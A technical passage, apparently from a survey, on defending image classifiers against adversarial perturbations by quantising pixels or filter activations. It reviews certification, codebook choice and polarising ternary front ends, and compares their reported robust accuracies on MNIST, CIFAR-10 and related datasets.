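The pixel's own code is therefore still the nearest, so the classifier receives the noise-free image with each true codeword replaced by its estimate. Each estimate can be off by up to ν, and the error is the same for every pixel that shares a code. If the classifier tolerates these errors, the whole system withstands perturbations five times as large.

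The factor of five is the least that these assumptions guarantee. The same three steps work whenever

ε + ν < 3Γ/8

If the codewords are black and white and the defender knows them exactly, then Γ = 1 and ν = 0, so the front end withstands any budget below 0.375, which is more than the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. This requires every clean pixel to be within 1/8 of black or white, but the grey edges of real digits don't meet that condition.

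### Checking every code within the attacker's reach

Real images need a test that allows for such exceptions. Chen and colleagues compute a certificate for one image at a time.

1. For each pixel, find the distance d to its nearest code, and list every code closer than d + 2ε. No perturbation within the budget can make any other code the nearest.
2. Form every image that takes one listed code for each pixel.
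3. Run the classifier on all of these images. If it gives the correct label every time, no attack within the budget can succeed.

With codes 0 and 1, a pixel of 0.35 is 0.35 from code 0 and 0.65 from code 1. A code is possible after perturbation if its distance from the pixel is at most the smallest distance plus twice the budget. With a budget of 0.1, this limit is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55, so only code 0 is possible. With a budget of 0.2, the limit is 0.75, so both codes are possible. In general, both are possible when the pixel's distance from 0.5 is no more than the budget. An image with m such pixels has 2ᵐ possible combinations of codes.

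That number grows quickly, so Chen and colleagues set a cap of between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰ codes per image (about 34 million to a billion) and did not certify any image above it. These are their results for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Budget ε | Certified | Some reachable code misclassified | Too many codes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
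| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The 96.43% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 beat the best certified figure that Chen and colleagues knew of, 94.18%, which came from a much more elaborate method. With only two grey levels, the attacker can put each danger-zone pixel on either side of the threshold independently, so every image in the third column has an adversarial perturbation. The true robust accuracy on these test images is therefore between 96.43% and 97.73%.

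At 0.3, the adversarially trained classifier with this codebook had 97.24% accuracy under attack but only 4.31% certified accuracy. Nearly all of the difference consists of images that required too much computation to check, so the low certified accuracy is not evidence that the defence fails on them.

The number of reachable codes also measures how badly a set of images suits a codebook. In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels can change code, which gives 2⁴⁷ reachable codes, or about 140 trillion. (Chen and colleagues give 47 as the number of codes, but by their own formula it is the exponent.) At a budget of 0.3, rounding reduces the average change if fewer than 30% of pixels can change code, and the average squared change if fewer than 9% can. Those 47 pixels are 6% of the image, so rounding helps by both measures.

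### Colour photographs fill the gaps

CIFAR-10 does not have this structure. Chen and colleagues attacked the ordinarily trained network with a budget of 2/255 and the adversarially trained one with 8/255, both for 40 steps.

| Levels per channel | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked at 2/255 | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 74.59% | 34.30% |
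| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 87.20% | 47.20% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |

For the adversarially trained network, the largest gain from rounding was 1.7 points. This may overstate the benefit, because the attack used exact gradients on the unrounded network but substitute gradients on the rounded one. Retraining the ordinary network on two-level images gave 80.38% clean accuracy and 46.44% accuracy under attack, but the budget was a quarter of the usual one.

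Changing the number of levels does not solve the problem. At a budget of 8/255, the danger zones cover 6% of the brightness range with two levels, 44% with eight and 94% with sixteen. Fewer levels mean fewer exposed pixels but larger jumps. For evenly spread values, rounding at one threshold doubles the average change that an attacker can cause, from ε to 2ε, and more levels do not help:

(k − 1) · 2ε · 1/(k − 1) = 2ε

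for any k whose danger zones do not overlap. The first two factors give the share of exposed pixels, and the last is the size of a jump. The attacker can reach this average in full, since each pixel value can move independently.

A codebook fitted to the data might do better than even spacing. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images in which one class is near 0.6 and the other near 1. The evenly spaced levels 0 and 1 merge the two classes, while codes at 0.6 and 1 keep them separate. A good codebook needs codes that are far apart but still represent the images well enough to classify them.

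On CIFAR-10, using fewer colours lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With 50 colours chosen by the algorithm, it scored 84.30% on clean images and 39.50% under attack. With 300 colours it scored 87.30% and 46.90%, about the same as with even spacing. Without adversarial training, the network with 300 colours scored 7.60% under attack at 2/255. On German traffic signs, the best codebook raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 74.34% to 76.66%. The gain on ImageNet was larger, from a very low 5.20% to 16.00% at 4/255.

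The CIFAR-10 training images contain about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clear clusters among them. The colours are densest along the line of greys, so the researchers' algorithm picked its codes there. These codes have many colours close to them and represent saturated colours badly.

A 7 × 7 × 7 colour grid would leave wide enough gaps for the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, but photographs do not keep to such a grid. Its 343 colours are 1/6 apart, so the condition ε + ν < 3Γ/8 would let it withstand perturbations of up to 0.0625, twice that budget. However, each clean pixel would have to lie within about five brightness steps of a grid colour in every channel.

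With 300 colours, the median CIFAR-10 image has about 300²⁷⁶ reachable codes, a number with more than 680 digits. This is equivalent to each of the 1,024 pixels being able to reach between four and five colours. No computer could check all the codes, but their number does not prove that any is misclassified. Chen and colleagues argue that an ordinary network has so many small regions with wrong labels around any image that some reachable code is very likely to fall in one. Their negative conclusion therefore applies only to classifiers that are not robust to begin with.

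Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, reported a far better result of about 79% on CIFAR-10 at both 8/255 and 16/255, using four levels per channel and no adversarial training. They attacked only with FGSM, without gradient substitution. Chen and colleagues retrained ordinary networks on two-level and eight-level images, which scored 46.44% and 28.13% respectively at only 2/255 under a 40-step attack with gradient substitution. The network designs differ, but the weaker attack is the more likely reason for most of the gap.

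### A separate codebook for each image

A single image can have clear gaps even if the dataset as a whole has none. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (Feng, Feng and Prakash, 2020) therefore computes a new codebook for each image.

They prove the advantage on a variant of MNIST in which each image has two shades of grey, at least w apart, and the shades differ from image to image. The front end puts its threshold halfway between the darkest and lightest pixels it receives. An attacker can move both extremes by up to ε, so the threshold also moves by at most ε. A dark pixel can rise by another ε. The two groups of pixels stay apart if 2ε is less than half the distance between the shades, which gives

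ε < w/4

If the defender knew the two shades in advance, the limit would be w/2, so letting the attacker influence the threshold halves it. No fixed codebook can give this guarantee for every image in the variant, even against pixel changes of one brightness step out of 255, because some images have a shade right next to one of the codebook's thresholds.

The defence helped less in experiments on photographs, which have more than two shades. Feng and colleagues combined the front end with adversarial training and attacked it with gradient substitution. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the adaptive codebook alone performed about as well as adversarial training without it. When they also added a blur that spares strong edges, accuracy under attack rose from 43.89% to 53.33% on RESISC45, a set of aerial images, and from 75.97% to 80.71% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

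In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) rounded pixel values before passing images to DINOv2, a large pretrained image network whose weights they left unchanged. On a set of everyday photographs, a PGD attack with a budget of 3/255 cut the network's accuracy from 94.89% to 0% without rounding. With each channel rounded to three levels, the network scored 85.85% on clean images and 80.08% under attack. Dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, raised these figures to 91.74% and 87.81%.

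The attacker in these tests did not account for the rounding. A plain blur, which has no thresholds, scored 88.60% against the same attack, so the figures do not show that thresholds erased the perturbation. Under an attack designed to survive preprocessing, plain three-level rounding fell to 65.66% and dithering to 75.23%. Belousov and colleagues also ran attacks that pass gradients straight through the rounding step, and they judge the defence robust to those too. The guarantee for separate pixels does not carry over to dithering, because a pixel that changes level also changes the error passed to its neighbours.

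### Changing the pixel values and keeping the picture

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in more than their pixel values, so a comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of the gaps. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the pixel values within each dataset but kept the pictures recognisable. They then trained and attacked new networks on each altered version.

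Smoothing makes MNIST less black and white. It replaces each pixel with the average over a small square around it wherever that average is higher, which gives the strokes grey borders. Saturation makes CIFAR-10 more extreme:

x̂ = ½ sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) + ½

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. Larger values of p push pixels towards 0 or 1, and an infinite p rounds them to those two levels. A pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. Values of p below 2 pull pixels towards mid-grey.

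On MNIST, adversarially trained networks gave these results at a budget of 0.3, where the numbers in the heading are the width of the averaging square in pixels:

| | Two levels | Original | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 98.1% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 83.1% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way had 98.5% to 99.3% clean accuracy on all nine versions, so the grey borders hardly affected recognition, even though they made the digits harder to defend.

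On CIFAR-10 the effect was much larger. The budget was 8/255.

| Saturation p | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 38.7% |
| 1.75 | 95.2% | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 2.25 | 94.8% | 85.4% | 44.4% |
| 2.5 | 94.8% | 84.8% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
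| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 79.9% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between p = 2 and p = 16, accuracy under attack rose by 36 points, while an ordinary network lost only about two points of clean accuracy. From p = 16 on, the attack changed almost no answers, and nearly all remaining errors were also errors on clean images.

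Ding and colleagues let the attacker perturb the images after the saturation, so these figures do not mean that a saturating front end would protect a classifier of photographs. An attacker who acts before the saturation can exploit its steep slope near mid-grey, which at p = 16 turns pixels of 0.49 and 0.51 into about 0.19 and 0.81. For two-level CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, Chen and colleagues let the attacker act before the rounding and measured 38.32% for a network adversarially retrained on such images, compared with the 79.7% in the table.

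Ding and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with their MNIST settings and measured 65.3% accuracy under attack. When they replaced the images with black-and-white drawings of their edges, accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%, even though an ordinary network classified the drawings less accurately than the original images (88.3% clean accuracy against 92.7%). The same caution applies to this result, because the attacker perturbed the drawings and had no influence on the edge detector.

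Two-level images also made robustness easier to prove. Ding and colleagues trained networks to keep down a provable upper limit on their error under attack. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, that limit was 3.00% on two-level MNIST and 37.70% on the original.

### Averages, volumes and distances

Gaps between pixel values do not guarantee gaps in a weighted sum, and summing can make matters worse. Ding and colleagues compare two tasks on images whose d pixels each take values evenly and independently between 0 and 1. In the first, the label depends on whether one particular pixel is above 0.5, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change the answer on a share 2ε of the images. In the second, it depends on whether the average of all pixels is above 0.5, and the attacker succeeds on at least

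1 − 1/(4dε²)

of them. For the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the first share is 6% and the second at least 92%. Both tasks have a classifier that makes no errors on clean images. The average is the normalised activation of a neuron with equal positive weights. Averaging thousands of independent values crowds it around 0.5, so nearly every image is in the danger zone.

Ding and colleagues also prove that, for pixels spread evenly over the whole range and ten equally common classes, a classifier with perfect clean accuracy is wrong or open to attack on at least 94% of inputs. The attacks in that example have an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes rather than the largest single change. The result therefore doesn't limit how robust a classifier can be to ℓ∞ attacks on photographs, and Ding and colleagues note that natural images are not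 spread evenly.

They also tested two possible explanations for the effect of saturation and smoothing. One, that pixels near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, seems to explain little of the effect. When they let the attack push pixel values outside the 0 to 1 range, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.1% on two-level MNIST and from 79.7% to 79.4% on two-level CIFAR-10.

Saturation also increases the distance between classes, which was the other possible explanation. Ding and colleagues shrank the contrast of original and two-level MNIST until the average ℓ2 distance between neighbouring images of different classes matched that of smoothed MNIST, 7.12. Accuracy under attack was then 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the two-level ones, so class distance alone does not account for the differences. Gaps between pixel values would explain this order.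 The shrunken two-level images contain only the values 0.09 and 0.91, which are further apart than the 0.6 that a threshold needs at this budget, whereas smoothing adds values between black and white.

### Separated classes without separated pixels

Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 classes and a similar distance, 0.180, between classes in a subset of ImageNet from which a few duplicate or noisy images were left out. The colour values in CIFAR-10 can still be crowded, because a different pixel can separate each pair of images. A threshold on one pixel has to avoid that pixel's value in every clean image.

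Yang and colleagues prove the existence of a robust classifier that assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible image. If the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image remains less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct. This classifier doesn't need gaps in its intermediate values, which may all change under attack as long as the nearest class stays the same.

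The construction assumes that one can measure distances to all possible images of a class, including ones nobody has collected, but a trained network has to generalise from examples. An adversarially trained network from Yang and colleagues withstood a 10-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.031 on about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.51% of test images. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern after adversarial retraining on rounded images, with nearly 100% in training and no more than 50% in testing.

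*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can easily reach 100% clean accuracy. It warns that the learner may still be unable to find the robust classifier.

A weighted sum can have a gap even when none of its pixels does. Take images with two pixels. In one class the pixels are equal and can have any value from 0 to 1. In the other the second pixel is always 0.4 brighter than the first. Each pixel takes every possible value, so any threshold on a single pixel has clean images in its danger zone. A neuron with weights −1 and 1 has the normalised activation

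z = (x₂ − x₁)/2

which is 0 for every image of the first class and 0.2 for every image of the second. A threshold at 0.1 then removes every perturbation smaller than 0.1. The two classes are 0.2 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so no classifier that labels both correctly could withstand a larger budget on all of these images.

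## Training filters to separate their outputs into clusters

The weights that leave a gap are easy to find by hand in the two-pixel example, but for real images Bakiskan and colleagues search for them by training. Their front end learns weighted sums whose values on clean images stay away from the thresholds, and then rounds those sums. They presented the design at a signal-processing conference in May 2020 and published the code.

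### From an image to a three-level code

The image goes through three operations before it reaches the classifier.

1. The front end slides a set of filters over the image. A filter is a small grid of weights w, and at each position it gives the weighted sum a = w·x of the pixels beneath it.
2. It divides each sum by the filter's ‖w‖₁, which gives the normalised activation z, a number between −1 and 1.
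3. It applies the ternary activation with thresholds at −c and c, where c is 0.5 for MNIST and 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST.

Suppose a filter has two weights, 3 and −1, and the pixels beneath it are 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 2.6 and ‖w‖₁ is 4, so z = 0.65 and the MNIST front end outputs +1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can make the pixels 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers z to 0.35 and changes the output to 0. Training is meant to find filters whose outputs rarely change under such an attack.

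Bakiskan and colleagues based their network on the small one that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, followed by two fully connected layers.

### A penalty for activations in the wrong place

Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the activations:

L = L_CE + (λ/K) · [B(z₁) + B(z₂) + … + B(z_K)]

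L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the true class a high probability. K is the number of front-end neurons, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The function B is called a bump regulariser because its graph has a bump over the activation values it penalises.

The penalty has to act on z rather than the raw sum a. If it acted on a, training could move every sum away from the thresholds by making all the weights ten times larger, but the attacker's shift would grow by the same factor. Scaling a filter leaves z unchanged, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the relative sizes or the signs of the weights.

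Training has three stages of 20 epochs each, where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

1. Spread the activations out. Randomly initialised filters give values of z that cluster around 0. The first regulariser, B₁(z) = exp(−z²/2σ₁²) with σ₁ = 0.35, pushes them towards −1 and 1. It equals 1 at z = 0, about 0.61 at 0.35 and 0.02 at 1.
2. Clear the thresholds. Once the activations are spread fairly evenly, a second regulariser with one bump on each threshold replaces the first: B₂(z) = exp(−(z − c)²/2σ₂²) + exp(−(z + c)²/2σ₂²), with σ₂ = 0.15. It pushes the activations into three clusters around −1, 0 and 1.
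3. Freeze the filters and retrain the classifier. The penalty is now gone, the ternary activation is in place, and the classifier learns to work with the rounded codes.

In the first two stages, λ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so that the filters adapt gradually. These stages involve no rounding, and in the third only the layers after the rounding still learn, so training never has to pass a gradient through a step function. It also needs no adversarial images.

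Bakiskan and colleagues gave the second regulariser the same width on both datasets, although the danger zone extends 0.3 either side of a threshold on MNIST and only 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The penalty falls to 14% of its peak at the edge of the MNIST zone but is still at 80% at the edge of the Fashion-MNIST zone, so on Fashion-MNIST it keeps pushing activations well after they are safe. On both datasets the push is strongest 0.15 from the threshold and almost vanishes at the threshold itself, where the penalty curve is flat.

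A low penalty also does not guarantee the condition of Proposition 1, which requires that no activations lie in danger zones. The penalty is an average over all activations, so it can be small while a few per cent of them remain in those zones. Training with B₁ cannot change some activations. An entirely black patch gives z = 0 for every filter. This is harmless because 0 is the centre of a safe range, but a uniformly grey patch with a brightness of 0.5 gives z = 0.5 for every filter whose weights are all positive, which is exactly on the threshold used for MNIST.

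Bakiskan and colleagues found that the three stages were enough for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For other data, they suggest repeating the second stage with more clusters each time until the activations are sufficiently polarised.

### Results under attack

Bakiskan and colleagues attacked the finished network with full knowledge of the front end, and replaced the step function with the identity on the backward pass. For PGD, they took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points and kept the most damaging result. For BIM, they took 20 steps from the clean image. The step size in both attacks was a tenth of the perturbation budget.

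| MNIST, budget 0.3 | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 21.9% | 0.47% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 97.5% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Polarising front end | 99.1% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 70.8% |

| Fashion-MNIST, budget 0.1 | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.6% | 19.7% | 1.49% | 0.11% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 77.9% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
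| Polarising front end | 87.3% | 69.4% | 54.9% | 44.5% |

The front end reduces clean accuracy by 0.3 points on MNIST and 4.3 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.9 and 7.8 for adversarial training. Under PGD, however, its accuracy is 16 points lower than adversarial training's on MNIST and 30 points lower on Fashion-MNIST.

The front end's apparent disadvantage against adversarial training depends on the attack. Under FGSM the two defences are level on MNIST. Switching from BIM to PGD lowers the front end's accuracy by 15.7 points on MNIST and 10.4 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 3.3 and 1.5 for the adversarially trained networks. The front end's accuracy was thus still falling steeply as the attack got stronger, and a longer or better search might well lower it further.

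The front end's clean and PGD scores differ by 28 points on MNIST and 43 on Fashion-MNIST, whereas perfect polarisation would make them equal. Bakiskan and colleagues plot the distribution of z after the first two stages but do not report what share of activations stays in danger zones, so readers cannot check how the amount of leakage relates to the loss of accuracy.

All three attacks use gradients, and on the front end they rely on a substitute for the step function. Bakiskan and colleagues reported no gradient-free attacks, no attacks that transfer adversarial images from another network, and no attacks designed around the front end's structure. An attack of the last kind could list the activations in danger zones and search for the combination of switches that does the most harm.

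Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already used such tests in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They attacked their own defence with gradients, with class scores alone, with the predicted label alone, and with images transferred from other networks. They also designed a new attack to exploit their model's structure. An attack that needs only the predicted label is especially informative about a quantised network because it does not rely on gradients, which are zero on the flat steps of the activations. Without such tests or a certificate, 70.8% and 44.5% are upper limits on the front end's robust accuracy.

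### Why the learned filters look like single pixels

After training, a typical filter has most of its weight on one pixel, so it roughly copies that pixel of the patch. Bakiskan and colleagues describe the learned filters as similar to "pixel bases". They don't derive this resemblance, but the definition of z gives a reason for it.

Because of the division by ‖w‖₁, z is a signed weighted average of the pixels, and averaging narrows a distribution. If the pixels vary independently with standard deviation s, then

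standard deviation of z = s · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A filter with a single non-zero weight keeps the full spread s. With n equal weights the spread shrinks to s/√n. The attacker's reach does not shrink at all, so the gap still has to be wider than 2ε.

For a 5 × 5 filter with equal weights and a pixel standard deviation of 0.25, the spread of z is 0.25/5 = 0.05. At the Fashion-MNIST budget of 0.1, the gap has to be wider than 0.2, or four standard deviations. Such a distribution cannot have two sizeable clusters on either side of the gap. If a share q of the activations lies above the gap and the rest below it, the averages of the two groups are more than 2ε apart, which means that

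standard deviation of z > 2ε · √(q(1 − q))

With a spread of 0.05 and a gap of 0.2, the smaller cluster can contain at most 6.7% of the activations. An even split requires a spread greater than ε, though a spread that large does not guarantee a gap. Averaging more than six of these pixels makes the spread too small.

Black-and-white pixels show how strict the MNIST budget is. The average of n such pixels takes the values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, so its gaps are 1/n wide. A gap wider than 0.6 then exists only for n = 1. Unequal weights help only if one pixel dominates. Suppose it carries a share m of the filter's total absolute weight. The remaining pixels can move z over a range of 1 − m, which leaves a gap of

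m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

This gap is wider than 0.6 only if m is more than 0.8. If every combination of black and white can occur in a patch, no other arrangement of weights leaves a gap that wide. The condition is looser at the Fashion-MNIST budget, where averaging up to four black-and-white pixels would satisfy it.

### Neighbouring pixels are alike

Pixels in real images do not vary independently, and this changes the calculation. If every pair of pixels in the patch has correlation ρ, a filter with n equal weights gives

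standard deviation of z = s · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.8, the 5 × 5 average keeps a spread of 0.22 instead of 0.05, nearly as much as a single pixel. The main obstacle to averaging similar pixels is therefore the sliding of the filter, not a lack of spread. As a 5 × 5 averaging filter moves across the straight edge of a broad white stroke, z goes through 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Two of these values lie well inside the MNIST danger zone, and every image with such an edge produces them. A single-pixel filter jumps from 0 to 1 at the same edge.

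Filters that subtract neighbouring pixels, such as edge detectors, do worse because similar values cancel. For two pixels with weights 1 and −1, the spread falls from 0.18 when the pixels are independent to 0.08 when their correlation is 0.8. A plot in *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bakiskan, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that covers the front end, shows an ordinary network's first-layer activations for a typical image patch crowded around zero.

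Subtraction did leave a gap for the two-pixel images, but natural images contain differences between neighbours of every size.

### Adversarial training finds similar filters

Mądry and colleagues had seen single-pixel filters before. They inspected two MNIST networks that they had adversarially trained from different random weights. Each used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. With the added constant and the ReLU that follows, such a filter computes

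ReLU(αx − β)

for one pixel x and constants α and β. If α = 1, a pixel darker than β − ε gives 0 whatever the attacker does within the budget. The layer thus passes on three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. Nobody had built this in.

The dissertation by Bakiskan looks for the same tendency in two larger networks, ResNet and VGG. For a filter with d weights it calculates

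((‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)² − 1)/(d − 1)

which is 0 if only one weight is non-zero and 1 if all weights have the same size. In both networks, adversarial training made the first-layer filters consistently more concentrated than ordinary training did. In later layers the two kinds of network overlapped too much for a clear conclusion. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is the one that determines the spread of z, so a more concentrated filter has a wider spread of clean values relative to the attacker's reach.

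Single-pixel thresholds alone do not make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. Unlike ternary rounding, a ReLU passes on every change to a bright pixel, which may partly explain why this network did worse than the front end, with its 70.8%. The difference may also be partly because the attack had exact gradients for the hand-built network but only substitute gradients for the rounded one.

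Thresholding filters are also a suspected cause of gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that MNIST networks with such filters are often weak against attacks that use no gradients. It also reports that the number of these filters does not reliably predict masking, and that a network with more of them sometimes does better. This evidence is too weak to show that the polarising front end masks gradients, but gradient-free attacks would have been an obvious way to test whether it does.

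### What the learned filters added to pixel rounding

If every filter copied one pixel, the front end would just round pixels. A single pixel with a positive weight gives z = x, which is never below 0, so the lower threshold would have no effect. On MNIST, the output would be 1 for pixels above 0.5 and 0 for the others, the same as two-level rounding. On Fashion-MNIST, the threshold would be 0.3. Further filters would add shifted copies of the same two-level image, with almost no new information. If an attacker pushed a grey pixel over the threshold, it would change in every copy.

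Chen and colleagues rounded pixels to two levels and then retrained ordinary networks on the rounded images, without adversarial training. Their results can stand beside those of the front end, with the attack given in each row:

| Defence and attack | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising front end, 20 steps | 99.1% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
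| Polarising front end, 100 steps from 20 starts | 99.1% | 70.8% | 87.3% | 44.5% |
| Pixels rounded to 0 or 1, 100 steps | 99.09% | 80.91% | 86.44% | 41.41% |
| Pixels rounded to two levels chosen by k-medoids, 100 steps | 98.99% | 80.66% | 87.86% | 51.53% |

Both groups used the same perturbation budgets and took their MNIST classifier from Mądry and colleagues, but their training and attacks differ. On the backward pass, Chen and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth staircase instead of the identity. Their attack took more steps than the BIM attack on the front end, but they report no restarts, whereas the PGD attack on the front end had 20 starting points.

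On MNIST, both pixel-rounding scores fall between the front end's two scores, as does the score for k-medoids levels on Fashion-MNIST. Only rounding to 0 or 1 on Fashion-MNIST scores below the front end under its stronger attack, by about three points. There, the choice of levels matters more than the choice between pixels and filters, since k-medoids gained ten points over fixed levels. The published figures therefore do not show whether learned filters are more or less robust than well-chosen pixel levels. Testing this would require running the same classifier once with learned filters and once with fixed single-pixel filters, under the same attack.

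The filters learned to be nearly single pixels, although nothing in the training required it. On these two datasets, such filters may be close to the best that one layer of weighted averages can do. If so, the result reflects the images more than the method.

A front end that acts like pixel rounding would also keep the original label for some digits that have been altered enough that people read them as different digits. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates this with a toy MNIST classifier that thresholds its inputs.

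### Colour photographs left open

Bakiskan and colleagues tested no colour images. They leave open how to obtain polarising filters for CIFAR and ImageNet, and how to combine the front end with nonlinearities deeper in the network so that a perturbation provably weakens as it passes through. They mention promising results from learning the filters without labels, but give no details.

Two years later, Bakiskan wrote more bluntly in a dissertation that the approach does not scale to datasets like CIFAR-10. A single layer is very limiting, and the penalty treats each activation separately, so it does not make the filters complement one another. Rounding their outputs loses much of the image. Patches of colour photographs also vary so much that most activations stay in the danger zones. Chen and colleagues had already predicted in 2018 that their case against rounding single pixels would extend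 to patches.

The dissertation gives neither a budget nor any measurements for the claim about danger zones. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, two danger zones would cover only about 6% of the range from −1 to 1. Most activations could be inside them only if they were concentrated near the thresholds, where the second regulariser should have the most effect.

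## Sparse ternary codes for natural images

One layer of polarising filters could not handle colour photographs, so the same group changed both the filters and the aim. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) no longer try to keep activations away from the quantisation thresholds. They represent each small image patch by a few strongly matching patterns from a large collection, keep only the sign of each pattern's contribution, and train a classifier to tolerate errors in that representation.

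### From a patch to a ternary code

The encoder cuts a CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels, moving two pixels at a time, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 patches with 48 values each. It compares each patch with a dictionary of 500 patterns, called atoms. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than a patch has values (here about ten times as many), so many combinations of atoms can reproduce the same patch.

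Bakiskan and colleagues learn the atoms from clean images without labels, by a standard method called sparse coding. It looks for a dictionary D and a list of coefficients α for each training patch x that together minimise the sum, over all patches, of

½‖x − Dα‖₂² + λ‖α‖₁

The squared term is large when the chosen atoms reproduce the patch badly, and the other term penalises using many atoms. Every atom d has length 1 (‖d‖₂ = 1).

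After training, the encoder uses the atoms but no longer solves this problem. It processes a new patch in four steps.

1. Compute the coefficient a = d·x for each of the 500 atoms.
2. Keep the 50 coefficients that are largest in absolute value and set the other 450 to zero.
3. Set each of these 50 to zero with a probability of 95%. This is dropout, which networks normally use only during training, but this encoder also uses it on test images.
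4. Round what is left. The output is sign(a)·‖d‖₁ if |a| ≥ βε‖d‖₁, with β = 3, and 0 otherwise.

On average, at most 2.5 of the 500 entries for a patch are non-zero. The factor ‖d‖₁ in the output is fixed for each atom, and Bakiskan and colleagues call it optional. Apart from that factor, the last step is a ternary activation on z = a/‖d‖₁ with thresholds at ±3ε.

A decoder with three convolutional layers turns the 225 codes into an array the size of the original image, and an ordinary ResNet-32 classifies that array. The decoder and classifier learn together from clean, labelled images, so the array need not resemble the image. For each test image, the system runs ten random encodings and averages the class probabilities.

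The argument for using a dictionary is that its coefficients cluster less around zero than an ordinary network's first-layer activations. Bakiskan and colleagues show this in histograms for eleven patches, and Bakiskan calls it a polarisation effect in the dissertation. However, the histograms plot the coefficients without dividing them by ‖d‖₁, so they do not show how many lie close to a threshold.

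### What the thresholds guarantee

Since an attacker can move z by at most ε, no attack within the budget can reverse the sign of a non-zero entry. Suppose the clean entry is positive, so that z ≥ βε. To make it negative, the attacker has to bring z down to −βε or below, a shift of at least 2βε. This is more than ε whenever

β > ½

Bakiskan and colleagues require β > 1, which is stricter than necessary for the sign guarantee. The extra margin also ensures that a perturbation cannot push a coefficient whose clean value is zero to the threshold.

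Entries can still vanish or appear. With β = 3 and a budget of 8/255, and leaving aside for the moment which coefficients rank in the top 50, the possibilities are:

| Clean size of z | In steps of an 8-bit pixel | Clean entry | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2ε | Below 16 | Zero | Nothing |
| From 2ε to 3ε | 16 to 24 | Zero | Make it appear |
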